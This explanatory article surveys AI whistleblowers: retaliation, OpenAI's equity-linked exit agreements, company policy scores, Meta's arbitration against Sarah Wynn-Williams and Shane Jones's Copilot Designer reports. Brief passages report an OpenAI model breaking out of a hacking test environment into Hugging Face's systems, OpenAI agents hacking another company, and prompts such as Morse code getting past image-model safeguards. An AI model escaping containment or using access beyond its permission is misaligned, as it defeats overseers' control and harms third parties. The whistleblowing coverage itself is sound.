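# What happens to AI whistleblowers: retaliation, new organisations and difficulty finding work

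## Who counts as an AI whistleblower and what can follow

An AI whistleblower is a current or former worker who discloses, inside or outside the organisation, a danger or wrong connected with its AI systems. Many have worked at frontier AI companies, the few firms that develop the most capable general models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Others worked at Microsoft, Meta or Tesla, or for the outsourcing firms that supply data labellers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI insiders, has found more than 70 cases connected with AI safety or large technology companies. It has published 22 of them, the earliest from 2018. Some whistleblowers kept their jobs afterwards, while others founded organisations, joined a rival, went to court or struggled to find work.

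Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle?* (2024) uses a broad definition of whistleblowing that goes back to the 1980s, in which current or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" to someone who may be able to act. The practice need not break any law, and telling a hotline counts as much as telling a newspaper. However, the definition does not explicitly include harms that a worker only fears, which are the subject of most AI safety warnings, so a definition of AI whistleblowing has to cover danger as well as wrongdoing.

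Many people who are whistleblowers in the ordinary sense have not made a protected disclosure, which is a report that the law shields from retaliation because of its content and who receives it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that American protections are generally weaker for private-sector staff than for public employees, and private companies build most of the large models.

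### Four groups that news reports mix

People who report internally are the hardest to count. If a manager listens and fixes the problem, nobody outside hears about it, so the known cases are mostly those that ended badly. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

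Most readers picture a whistleblower as someone who goes to a regulator or the press. Lukasz Krupski took concerns about Tesla's driver-assistance software to both, and Frances Haugen did the same with concerns about Facebook's algorithms. In July 2024, a group from OpenAI complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, about the company's secrecy agreements.

Some people resign with a public warning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster on OpenAI's governance team, did so in 2024, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) mentions an Anthropic researcher who did so after OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company. People who resign this way may reveal little. When Kokotajlo and 12 others published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers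 saying?* called the group whistleblowers in its headline but complained about the lack of detail. The only specific allegation it found in Kokotajlo's remarks to the *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. An insider's judgement that an employer is mishandling a danger is still useful information, though it is weaker evidence than a document.

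Staff who lose their jobs for protesting against a contract that the public already knows about are a different case, because their protest discloses nothing. In April 2024, for example, Google fired 28 workers at once after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. There is still a case for calling such people whistleblowers, because Santa Clara University's *Whistle Blowing in the Public Sector* lists refusing to take part in wrongdoing as one way of blowing the whistle. It takes its list from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group.

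From here on, "AI whistleblower" includes people who report internally, people who go to a regulator or the press, and people who resign with a warning. It excludes people who protested against contracts, unless they also disclosed a danger or wrong in an AI system. This definition affects the results considerably. Google alone dismissed 28 protesters, more than AIWI's 22 published cases, so including them would make dismissal look like the normal outcome. Excluding people who resigned would remove several who now have good jobs in AI, while excluding internal reporters would leave out both the cases where the company listened and those where it quietly fired the person.

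Some cases are disputed under any definition. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. A member of Congress said that the company seemed to be firing whistleblowers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, called the whistleblower label "complicated" and quoted the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations. The three deny leaking anything. They say that they spoke up about safety and worked with outside evaluators as their jobs required, and that OpenAI punished them for it. If so, they count as internal reporters. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the breaches went beyond work with an evaluator.

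### The usual order of events

Stripped of its variations, a case runs like this:

1. The worker tells someone inside: a manager, a senior executive, a hotline or the board.
2. No satisfactory response comes. The company may dispute the danger, or accept it and do nothing.
3. The worker goes outside, to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public.
4. The employer reacts. It may change the product, deny the claim, hunt for the source or retaliate, and it can do several of these at once.
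5. The worker stays, resigns or loses the job.
6. After a departure comes a legal claim, a new job, a new organisation or unemployment. These overlap, since a lawsuit can run for years beside a new job.

Four of AIWI's six named cases go from an internal report to an outside one. Its summaries of press reports also give an example of the hunt for a source: OpenAI built a tool that used internal messages and email to work out which employees had had access to leaked information. (AIWI did not ask the companies to confirm any of this.)

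Whistleblowers outside AI follow a less fixed order of reporting. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to an outsider, and at least 83 per cent had reported to one by their last report. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, and most insiders spoke up while they still had the job.

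Neither collection can show how often an internal report works. Beri and Baker used only well-known cases in which the whistleblower got the information out, and AIWI searched for cases that had already become public. Both therefore miss workers who told a manager and got a sensible answer, as well as those who were brushed off and let the matter drop. So the second step, the failure inside the company, appears in these cases partly because of how they were found.

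Some people also skip steps or take them in a different order. Kokotajlo resigned before publicly criticising OpenAI. Wang, Korbak and Balesni published their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership only after the company had fired them. Shane Jones took concerns about Microsoft's image generator to regulators and the public in 2024, and had not left Microsoft as of AIWI's last update in March 2026.

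### Employment and contract terms

Retaliation is harm, such as dismissal, demotion, threats or a lawsuit, that an employer does to a worker for raising a concern. It doesn't always involve losing a job. In Beri and Baker's sample, harassment (27 to 37 per cent of cases) was somewhat more common than unjust dismissal (20 to 30 per cent). They give ranges because information is missing for some cases.

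The word "because" makes that definition difficult to apply. Most private-sector jobs in the United States are at-will, so either side can end them at any time, for no reason or for any reason the law does not forbid. An employer can therefore say very little about a dismissal, and the worker has to work out the motive. Korbak says that OpenAI gave its reason only orally, without details. Writing about the executive whom OpenAI fired in January, Sayidali and colleagues say that almost no one can prove retaliation. A company with a good reason for a dismissal may also be unable to convince anyone of it.

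Two kinds of contract restrict what a worker may say. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing the employer's confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the employer, even with information that is already public. Someone under an NDA alone may still call the company reckless, but may not publish the confidential test result that would support the charge. Kokotajlo was in roughly this position when he left OpenAI. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, but the confidentiality terms from the start of his job still applied, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Courts might well refuse to enforce such contracts against a genuine whistleblower, but, as *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out, the threat of a lawsuit can silence people even if the lawsuit would fail.

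Vested equity is company shares, or share-like units, that a worker has already earned, usually by staying for a set time. Workers who leave expect to lose equity that has not yet vested, but losing vested equity is closer to handing back wages. This makes the threat of losing it powerful in an industry where shares make up much of workers' pay.

Forced arbitration is a contract term that sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Workers typically accept it when they take the job, before any dispute arises. Sayidali and colleagues describe these clauses as a way for companies to keep disputes out of view. Potential whistleblowers cannot take warning or encouragement from cases they never hear about.

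Blacklisting is when several employers refuse to hire someone because of past conduct, whether they agree to do so or each act on the person's reputation. An agreement might leave emails as evidence, but there is almost no record when employers act on reputation. Rejected applicants also seldom learn the reason, so a claim of blacklisting is hard to confirm and about as hard to refute.

### Why AI safety warnings are an awkward case

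Whistleblower law developed largely around fraud, pollution and broken safety rules, where an insider can point to a violation, but much of what worries AI insiders breaks no law. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose internal tests show that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks once a user gets round its restrictions. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to evade, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. It is uncertain whether any of this is illegal, or whether an employee fired for telling a government agency in confidence would have any remedy. Employees who report breaches of a company's own safety rules may also lack protection. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* criticises a proposed federal law for leaving such breaches out.

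The harm that AI whistleblowers warn about has also often not happened yet. In American law, a common test for warnings that allege no violation is whether they reveal a "substantial and specific danger". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that an AI whistleblower may struggle to meet this test, because nobody can predict when or how the danger will arise and experts disagree about its size. Sayidali and colleagues are less worried about the wording, since courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak. They think the larger problem is that the federal statute that uses the phrase covers only government employees.

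In summer 2026, an OpenAI model being tested for hacking ability broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and told a government body would have had unclear protection, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The break-in makes later warnings more credible, but a warning is most useful before the event, when the person giving it has the least evidence.

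A whistleblower's evidence may be a trade secret. Details of a model's design or a company's security can be the best evidence of a danger and also what a competitor most wants. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection, accept that an overly broad law would let a disgruntled employee pass technical secrets to rivals.

Finally, few employers have comparable jobs. An accountant who exposes a fraud can apply to thousands of firms, but someone who trains or tests frontier models has only a handful of options, and people at those companies tend to know one another. Beri and Baker call the industry relatively tight-knit and expect whistleblowers to face serious social consequences. This is plausible, but their evidence is thin, consisting mainly of one former OpenAI researcher's remarks about gossip in San Francisco. Because the skills are also scarce, a rival may want them badly enough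 to overlook a whistleblower's history, and some who signed the 2024 letter did find work at another frontier company.

### The Right to Warn letter

The letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June 2024 with 13 signatories, 11 of them current or former OpenAI staff and two from Google DeepMind. It asked AI companies to make four commitments. First, they would drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and would not interfere with anyone's vested equity in response to such criticism. Second, they would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Third, they would let staff raise concerns openly, including in public, provided that trade secrets stayed protected. Fourth, they would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had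 failed. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous route once one existed. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

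## Exit agreements and the money at stake

The Right to Warn letter put contracts first among its demands because, less than three weeks earlier, it had come out that OpenAI had for years asked departing workers to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred signatories from mentioning that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees were silent because they were content or because they had signed it.

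### How OpenAI's exit agreement worked

The journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms on the news site Vox on 17 May 2024. Willison (2024) reproduces the central passage of that article, and AIWI adds detail from later coverage. For someone leaving before that date, the process went roughly like this:

1. The worker already had confidentiality duties from the start of the job, at least in Kokotajlo's case. These continued after the job ended.
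2. On leaving, the worker received a second document, the exit agreement, which contained both an NDA and a non-disparagement agreement.
3. Anyone who signed gave up the right to criticise OpenAI for life, and also promised to do nothing that might damage its finances or reputation.
4. Anyone who signed also had to keep quiet about the agreement. Even acknowledging that the NDA existed was a breach.
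5. A worker who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all vested equity.

An ordinary severance agreement offers extra money in exchange for promises. OpenAI's agreement instead put vested equity at risk, so the people who had stayed longest, and probably knew most, had the most to lose by refusing. OpenAI could also have cancelled someone's equity without first winning a lawsuit, and the worker would then have had to bring a legal claim to get it back.

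AIWI traces the equity threat to 2017. It quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote that everyone had signed until Kokotajlo refused. His claim is probably too strong, because there would be no record of a person who refused and said nothing. A post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, estimated that more than 500 people may have signed.

### What Kokotajlo stood to lose

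Kokotajlo announced his resignation on LessWrong in April 2024, after two years at OpenAI, but did not mention the exit agreement. On 11 May he confirmed in a comment there that he had refused to sign it. He thought the equity he was giving up was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. News outlets later valued the equity at about $1.7 million to $2 million.

If Kokotajlo's equity was worth $1.7 million and made up 85 per cent of what his family had, their total was $2 million, and refusing to sign would have left them with $300,000. If the equity was worth $2 million, the total was about $2.35 million and they would have kept about $350,000. Both estimates are rough because Kokotajlo wrote that it was unclear how to value the equity, and the dollar figures came from the press.

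Other OpenAI staff have had a similar share of their wealth tied up in the company. In July 2026, Ho, a researcher who had just left to start a company, told Fortune (2026) that the vested equity was a "huge proportion of my net worth". Ho was worried about owning locked-up shares, not about a non-disparagement agreement.

By refusing to sign, Kokotajlo risked $2 million to keep only the right to criticise OpenAI, since his original confidentiality duties still applied. He wrote that he wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future" but was not yet sure what he would want to say. He could stay silent for as long as he liked and still speak later, which signing would have ruled out for life. Whether that was worth $2 million depended on how OpenAI would behave, and he had left because he expected it to behave badly.

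### OpenAI's reversal

Kokotajlo's comment spread widely on the social network X. Six days later, Vox published its article, which cited his disclosure. Piper said in a later interview that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of publication. His comment could plausibly have prompted her investigation, but AIWI found no confirmation from Piper.

On 18 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted an apology in which he wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", as quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign an exit agreement. Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman also said he had not known about the provision. Vox then published evidence that senior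 leaders, including Altman, had known about the provision and approved it. This evidence is hard to reconcile with his account, unless he approved documents without taking in what they said.

OpenAI told former employees on 23 May that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreement. It released former staff from the clauses they had signed, except where the company had also agreed not to criticise the worker.

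OpenAI did not take Kokotajlo's equity in the end, so it is wrong to say that he paid $2 million to speak. But he had good reason to expect to lose it, and he accepted that loss before anyone offered him a way out. Altman says OpenAI never used the provision, which may well be true. The provision could still have done harm, because the threat of losing equity can persuade people to sign even if the company never carries it out.

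It is less clear how many people the reversal freed. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing a majority of past employees. AIWI counts only five who have said publicly that the company released them, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, since most people have no reason to announce their release. The exception for mutual agreements is more concerning, because senior people seem more likely to have negotiated one and may also have the most to disclose.

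The reversal was also voluntary. Lawfare, a legal publication quoted by AIWI, pointed out that the law that had allowed OpenAI to propose these terms had not changed and any other frontier AI company could propose similar ones. Bills in Congress would make such terms unenforceable against people who report AI dangers.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Whether workers may criticise OpenAI in public is a separate question from whether they may give confidential information to a regulator. The July 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower law by stopping staff from warning regulators about serious AI risks.

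No result of the complaint is publicly known. The SEC may have done nothing, or it may have investigated without saying so, so the complaint can't be judged a success or a failure. It did attract political attention. Five senators wrote to Altman that month, asking OpenAI to confirm that it had removed any terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley asked about possible SEC investigations, changes to the NDAs, and how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities.

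In October 2024, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which it said was long-standing. The policy permits staff to report to government agencies, including the SEC. This addresses the main charge in the complaint, at least on paper, but AIWI warns that the policy's promises against retaliation may not be legally binding.

### Company policies in 2026

Anthropic's standard severance agreements also contained non-disparagement clauses, which came under public discussion in July 2024. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since 1 June, about a week after OpenAI's message to former staff. McCandlish added that people who had signed one were free to say so and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause.

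The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the most recent comparison of companies, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. Two of its items are each scored out of 10. The first covers whether a company states explicitly that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. The second covers whether it protects responsible disclosure to the media when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent.

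| Company | Exception to NDAs and non-disparagement agreements | Protection for disclosure to the media | Published whistleblowing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 0 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 10 | No, only Google's code of conduct |
| OpenAI | 7 | 5 | Yes |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | No, only a code of conduct and a harassment policy |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | No |

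In the previous edition, Anthropic scored 10 on the first item, and Google and OpenAI scored 7 each. Google's score has since risen, but the new score is based largely on answers to the institute's survey, so outsiders cannot check the policy. A zero may mean only that the institute found no information, so it does not prove that xAI or DeepSeek would enforce a non-disparagement agreement against someone who gave a safety warning.

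Anthropic's two scores are the most useful to a potential whistleblower. The company states in its policy that secrecy agreements do not block safety reports, but it offers no stated protection to someone who goes to a journalist after the official routes fail. The fourth demand of the Right to Warn letter was meant to cover a similar situation.

These scores mostly measure written policies, which can differ from what a company does. Meta averaged 4.7 out of 10 across the items on policy quality, close to OpenAI's 5.4, but the institute said Meta had undermined its policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

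### Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams

That former employee is Sarah Wynn-Williams, who was director of global public policy at Facebook, now Meta, until 2017. Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out in March 2025. Most of it is not about AI, but one allegation concerns automated advertising. She says Facebook detected when teenage girls deleted selfies and then showed them advertisements for beauty products. In April 2025, she told a Senate subcommittee that Meta's AI model Llama had contributed to Chinese progress in AI, including DeepSeek's. Meta rejected her testimony as false. She is only partly an AI whistleblower, but her case is the clearest example of a technology company enforcing the kind of promise that Kokotajlo refused to make.

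Wynn-Williams and Meta disagree about how she came to sign her severance agreement. She says in her *Complaint* (2026) that Meta fired her in August 2017, when an investigation into her allegations of sexual harassment by an executive seemed inevitable. She says that she had to sign it before she could claim back more than $300,000 in business expenses or keep health cover for herself and her two children. The agreement banned "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta and its staff, and required disputes to go to arbitration.

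Meta says she entered into the agreement voluntarily. At a court hearing in August 2026, the company argued that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. The payout weakens her claim that she had no reasonable alternative but doesn't refute it, because someone can receive a large sum and still sign under pressure.

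Just before the book came out, Meta began arbitration and asked for an emergency order. Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025) reports that Wynn-Williams did not attend the hearing. PPC Land reports that, according to her complaint, Meta had sent the notice to an email address she had not used for years. The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, found that Meta was likely to win its contract claim and would suffer irreparable loss without an order.

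Gowen's order forbids her to promote the book or disparage Meta or its employees, and The Washington Times (2025) notes that this applies whether or not she thinks her comments are true. The order also required her to stop the book's publication as far as she could. Gowen had no power over the publisher, Macmillan, which had not signed the severance agreement, so the book stayed on sale and became a bestseller.

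Meta told KQED, a Californian broadcaster, that it had acted because the allegations were false and defamatory. It described the book as a mixture of old claims about the company and false accusations about its executives. It said it had fired Wynn-Williams for poor performance and "toxic behavior", and that an investigation at the time had found her harassment allegations misleading and unfounded. She replies that Meta has never sued her for defamation, where truth would be a defence. The order does not resolve these disputes, because a non-disparagement claim does not require the company to prove that the criticism is false.

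According to PPC Land, Meta is claiming $50,000 in damages for each violation of the severance agreement, along with further damages and a share of the book's proceeds. In March 2026, Meta also asked the arbitrator for a $1,500 sanction for each violation of the order. Politicians and journalists often describe the $50,000 less exactly, as a fine for each breach of the order. Slashdot's *Meta's UK Arbitration 'Threatens to Bankrupt' Facebook Whistleblower, Says Her Lawyer* summarises a debate in which Louise Haigh, a British member of Parliament, described it that way.

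At $50,000 each, 16 violations would cost Wynn-Williams $800,000, more than the payout Meta says she received. Her possible debt grows with every statement that an arbitrator might count as a violation, and she cannot be sure which statements those are. According to her complaint, Meta treats almost anything that draws attention to her as promotion of the book. Kokotajlo, by contrast, could lose his equity only once, and he knew roughly how much it was worth.

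In response, she sat on stage for an hour without speaking at the Hay Festival, a British literary event, in May 2026, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Blueprint prize winner fights her gag order in court*. At other events she has talked about AI and digital warfare but avoided mentioning Meta or the book. She says Meta has monitored these appearances and used them to seek sanctions.

On 25 June 2026, she sued Meta in federal court in California and asked it to set the order aside. She argues that she signed under duress, that the order violates her constitutional right to free speech, and that a federal law on forced arbitration invalidates Meta's claim. Meta says she broke her agreement and wrote a book full of inaccuracies, as Fortune (2026) reported the next day.

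Wilkins (2026) reported in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* that the order was still in force in early December 2026. Wynn-Williams could not discuss what she saw at Facebook when she gave the annual Orwell Lecture in London on 26 November. She said that she was scared and might end up "crushed and bankrupted". In *Emily Maitlis's diary*, Maitlis (2026) reported from the lecture that the British government would ban NDAs that cover up harassment or discrimination from January 2027. The ban would not release an engineer whose NDA covered evidence of a dangerous AI system.

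## Whistleblowers who stayed at their company

Kokotajlo and Wynn-Williams had left before their disputes with their employers became public. Shane Jones was still working at Microsoft when he complained about the company to politicians, a regulator and its board, and AIWI still listed him there two years later. Neel Nanda signed the Right to Warn letter under his own name and continued to lead a research team at Google DeepMind. People who stay don't face an exit agreement, but they depend on the company for pay, promotion and worthwhile work, so it can punish them without dismissing them. Two organisers of a 2018 protest at Google say the company punished them in this way.

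### Shane Jones's reports at Microsoft

Jones was a principal software engineering lead who had been at Microsoft for about six years. He did not work on its image generator, Copilot Designer, but tested it for weaknesses in his free time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Copilot Designer used DALL-E 3, a model made by Microsoft's partner OpenAI, so it was unclear which company should fix its faults.

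On 1 December 2023, Jones told his managers that he had found a way round some of DALL-E 3's safeguards against harmful images. They asked him to also report it through Microsoft's system for security incidents. He received a reply the same day, which he later gave to the news site GeekWire for *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt to expose DALL-E 3 safety*. The reply said that the problem did not seem to affect Microsoft's network or accounts, suggested that he try OpenAI's website, and ended "I am proceeding with case closure". Jones sent the details to OpenAI through its website on 9 December and heard nothing back.

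Five days later, Jones published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3, and let his managers know. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the letter deleted immediately and would email its reasons. Jones deleted it, but he says he never received the reasons, although he asked for them repeatedly over the following month. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board, and in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a later letter to Microsoft's own board, Jones wrote that he still did not know whether the company had passed on his warning.

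In late January 2024, fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread online. The news site 404 Media traced them to a group on the messaging app Telegram that commonly used Microsoft's image tool. On 30 January, Jones wrote to two senators, a member of the House of Representatives and Washington State's attorney general, describing the risks and what he called Microsoft's efforts to silence him. He then met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and gave them documents. When GeekWire asked whether he considered himself a whistleblower and would seek legal protection if necessary, he said yes.

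Jones also kept raising his concerns inside the company. On 14 February, he posted a long criticism of Copilot Designer on an internal forum, where it received more than 70,000 views. He met senior managers responsible for the product and sent several reports to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. He found that emails to the office went to five employees and that reports had no tracking numbers. One of the product's senior leaders told him that the office did not forward such reports to the product team.

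On 6 March, Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, and to a committee of Microsoft's board. In December he had reported a way to get round the safeguards, but he now said that ordinary requests could also produce harmful images. The prompt "car accident", for example, sometimes produced a sexualised picture of a woman. He sent the board a link to more than 200 images.

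He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. Failing that, he wanted the company to warn users and change the Android app's age rating from suitable for everyone to 17 and over. He also asked the board for independent inquiries into the legal department's conduct, the marketing of the product and how Microsoft handled reports about AI.

### Microsoft's response and the changes to the product

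Microsoft said in January that it had investigated the vulnerability Jones originally reported and found that his techniques did not bypass the safety filters in any of its image tools. OpenAI said the same about its own systems. Outsiders cannot easily check these claims because Jones's published letters do not explain the technique. Even if both companies were right, their responses did not address his March complaint, which did not involve a bypass.

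Microsoft also said it had recommended its internal channels to Jones before he went public. This is a weak reply because, by his account, he had used the incident system his managers chose and his case was closed within a day. Microsoft later added to its statement that it had encouraged him to contact OpenAI and that one of its senior product leaders had passed on his feedback. In March, the company said it appreciated his testing and again referred to its internal channels (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*).

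Microsoft changed Copilot Designer within two days of the March letters. CNBC had reproduced some of the images that Jones described, including violent ones produced by the prompt "pro choice". By 8 March, the tool was blocking that prompt, along with "pro life" and "four twenty", a reference to cannabis. It also blocked requests for images of teenagers with assault rifles and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. Stuff tried the three phrases and confirmed that they were blocked (*Microsoft censors Copilot AI prompts*, 2024).

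Microsoft described the changes as part of its continuous monitoring, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Is Blocking Terms That Cause Its AI To Go Rogue*. Given the timing, Jones's letters or the news coverage of them very likely prompted the changes. The changes were narrow. The Decoder noted that the tool could still produce violent car crashes and Disney characters, and blocking a phrase does not alter what the underlying model can draw. Copilot Designer stayed on the market throughout. The FTC confirmed that it had received Jones's letter but said nothing more, and AIWI's *Shane Jones* found no public information on whether the FTC or Microsoft's board had acted on his requests.

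The latest evidence that Jones still works at Microsoft is AIWI's list of cases, last updated in March 2026. AIWI's case study gives his title as principal software engineering manager, the same title The Decoder used in March 2024, so there is no sign of a demotion. But AIWI did not check with Microsoft, and the listing is not proof that he was still there in December.

An employee who keeps their job and title can still face quieter retaliation, such as a poor performance review or a missed promotion. Jones does not allege either in his letters, but he does complain that Microsoft silenced and ignored him. His relations with OpenAI seem to have improved. The company met him to discuss his concerns and later thanked him publicly for discovering that prompts in Morse code could get past its safeguards.

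### Neel Nanda and the anonymous signatories

Nanda was the only person to sign the Right to Warn letter by name while working at one of the companies where its signatories had worked. His team at Google DeepMind does mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what a trained neural network has learned and how it computes its answers. AIWI reports that he still leads the team, and *Neel Nanda*, a profile from MATS, a research training programme where he mentors, lists him as a senior research scientist. *MIT Technology Review* has since put him on its list of innovators under 35.

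DeepMind had little reason to punish Nanda for signing the letter. It described dangers across the whole industry without alleging any particular failure at DeepMind, and it revealed no confidential results. Most of the signatories came from OpenAI, where a scandal over exit agreements had preceded the letter. Google did not respond to journalists who asked about it. Nanda's views are also unlikely to have surprised DeepMind, which pays him to work on the kind of problem the letter warned about. He writes in *About Me* that the main goal of his work is to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe.

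His case shows that a DeepMind researcher could sign a general public warning and keep a senior job. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen to someone who published the results of a failed safety test.

The four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, and the letter said that some signatories feared retaliation. They had reason to be cautious, because OpenAI had promised less than three weeks earlier to stop threatening people's vested equity. OpenAI's public reply was mild. A spokesperson agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to a hotline that had let staff raise concerns anonymously since April 2024.

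Outsiders cannot tell whether the four stayed, resigned or lost their jobs. If OpenAI later dismissed one of them for another stated reason, nobody outside would know to connect the dismissal with the letter. It is also unclear whether the company ever identified them. Its tool for finding leakers would have been of little use because the letter contained no leaked information.

The one current DeepMind signatory gave his name, while the four from OpenAI did not. This does not show that staff felt safer at DeepMind, because one person is too few for such a comparison and any DeepMind employees who felt unsafe could have declined to sign.

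### Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton at Google

In November 2018, about 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The organisers included Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google and now runs the messaging service Signal, and Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at Google's YouTube. In an email to colleagues the following April, both said that Google had retaliated against them. Stapleton said it had demoted her, and Whittaker said it had told her she would have to abandon her "work on AI ethics" and her work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation she had co-founded.

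Google denied retaliating and said that it regularly gave staff new assignments and reorganised teams. Both women left in 2019.

The two had collected stories from other employees after the walkout. The AI Now Institute quotes their conclusion that people who report discrimination, abuse and unethical conduct are "punished, sidelined, and pushed out". The institute is not neutral, because its co-founder was involved in the dispute, and people with bad experiences were probably more likely to send in a story. Google's explanation is also difficult to test, because large companies reorganise constantly, and a reorganisation can look the same from outside whether the motive is revenge, cost or a change of strategy. Platformer has described a pattern at Google, Meta and Twitter in which staff hired to prevent harm speak out and the company then eliminates their team in a reorganisation, saying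 that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

Whittaker's and Stapleton's accounts describe what can happen to critics who stay at their company. The walkout they organised was a protest about harassment, so it did not make them AI whistleblowers. Whittaker's account is the closer comparison because she says Google told her to drop work on AI.

### Possible reasons why some kept their jobs

| | Jones | Nanda | Four anonymous OpenAI staff | Whittaker and Stapleton |
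|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they made public | Harmful images from one product, and poor handling of reports | A general warning about the industry | The same general warning | A protest over harassment, then their own treatment |
| Confidential documents | Gave documents to Senate staff, contents not public | None in the letter | None in the letter | Not the subject of the dispute |
| Seniority | Principal engineer | Team leader | Unknown | Research group leader and marketing manager |
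| Publicity | National press | Named among 13 signatories | None as individuals | National press |
| Support from colleagues | A widely read internal post, and praise on LinkedIn | 12 other signatories | 12 other signatories | Thousands joined the walkout |
| Known result | At Microsoft in March 2026 | Still leads his team | Unknown | Both left in 2019 |

Avoiding leaks probably helped Nanda, and it may have helped Jones. Much of Jones's public evidence consisted of pictures that anyone with access to Copilot Designer could have made, and a document in which OpenAI had acknowledged the problem of sexualised images. He revealed some internal details, such as the five people behind the reporting address, but these were of little use to a competitor. If the documents he gave to Senate staff were confidential, his case would show that an employee can share confidential material and keep their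 job. But Whittaker and Stapleton say that Google punished them for organising a protest, so avoiding leaks can't be enough on its own.

Seniority does not explain who stayed and who left, since Whittaker also led a group and left. None of the people known to have stayed was junior, so their cases don't show how a new graduate or a contractor would have fared. Nanda's scarce skills may have protected him, but there is no similar signatory with common skills to compare him with.

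Publicity may have protected Jones. Firing him in March 2024, when the FTC and Senate staff already had his complaints, would have looked like retaliation and drawn more attention to the images. But Whittaker and Stapleton were also well known, and publicity did not prevent the treatment they describe.

The pair with by far the most support from colleagues reported the worst treatment. This may be because an employer sees the organiser of a mass protest as a bigger threat than an engineer who writes letters, so it doesn't show that support is harmful. People with support may also choose to leave. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a researcher who writes as turntrout describes organising a petition over military AI that more than 250 of the company's staff signed, and then leaving.

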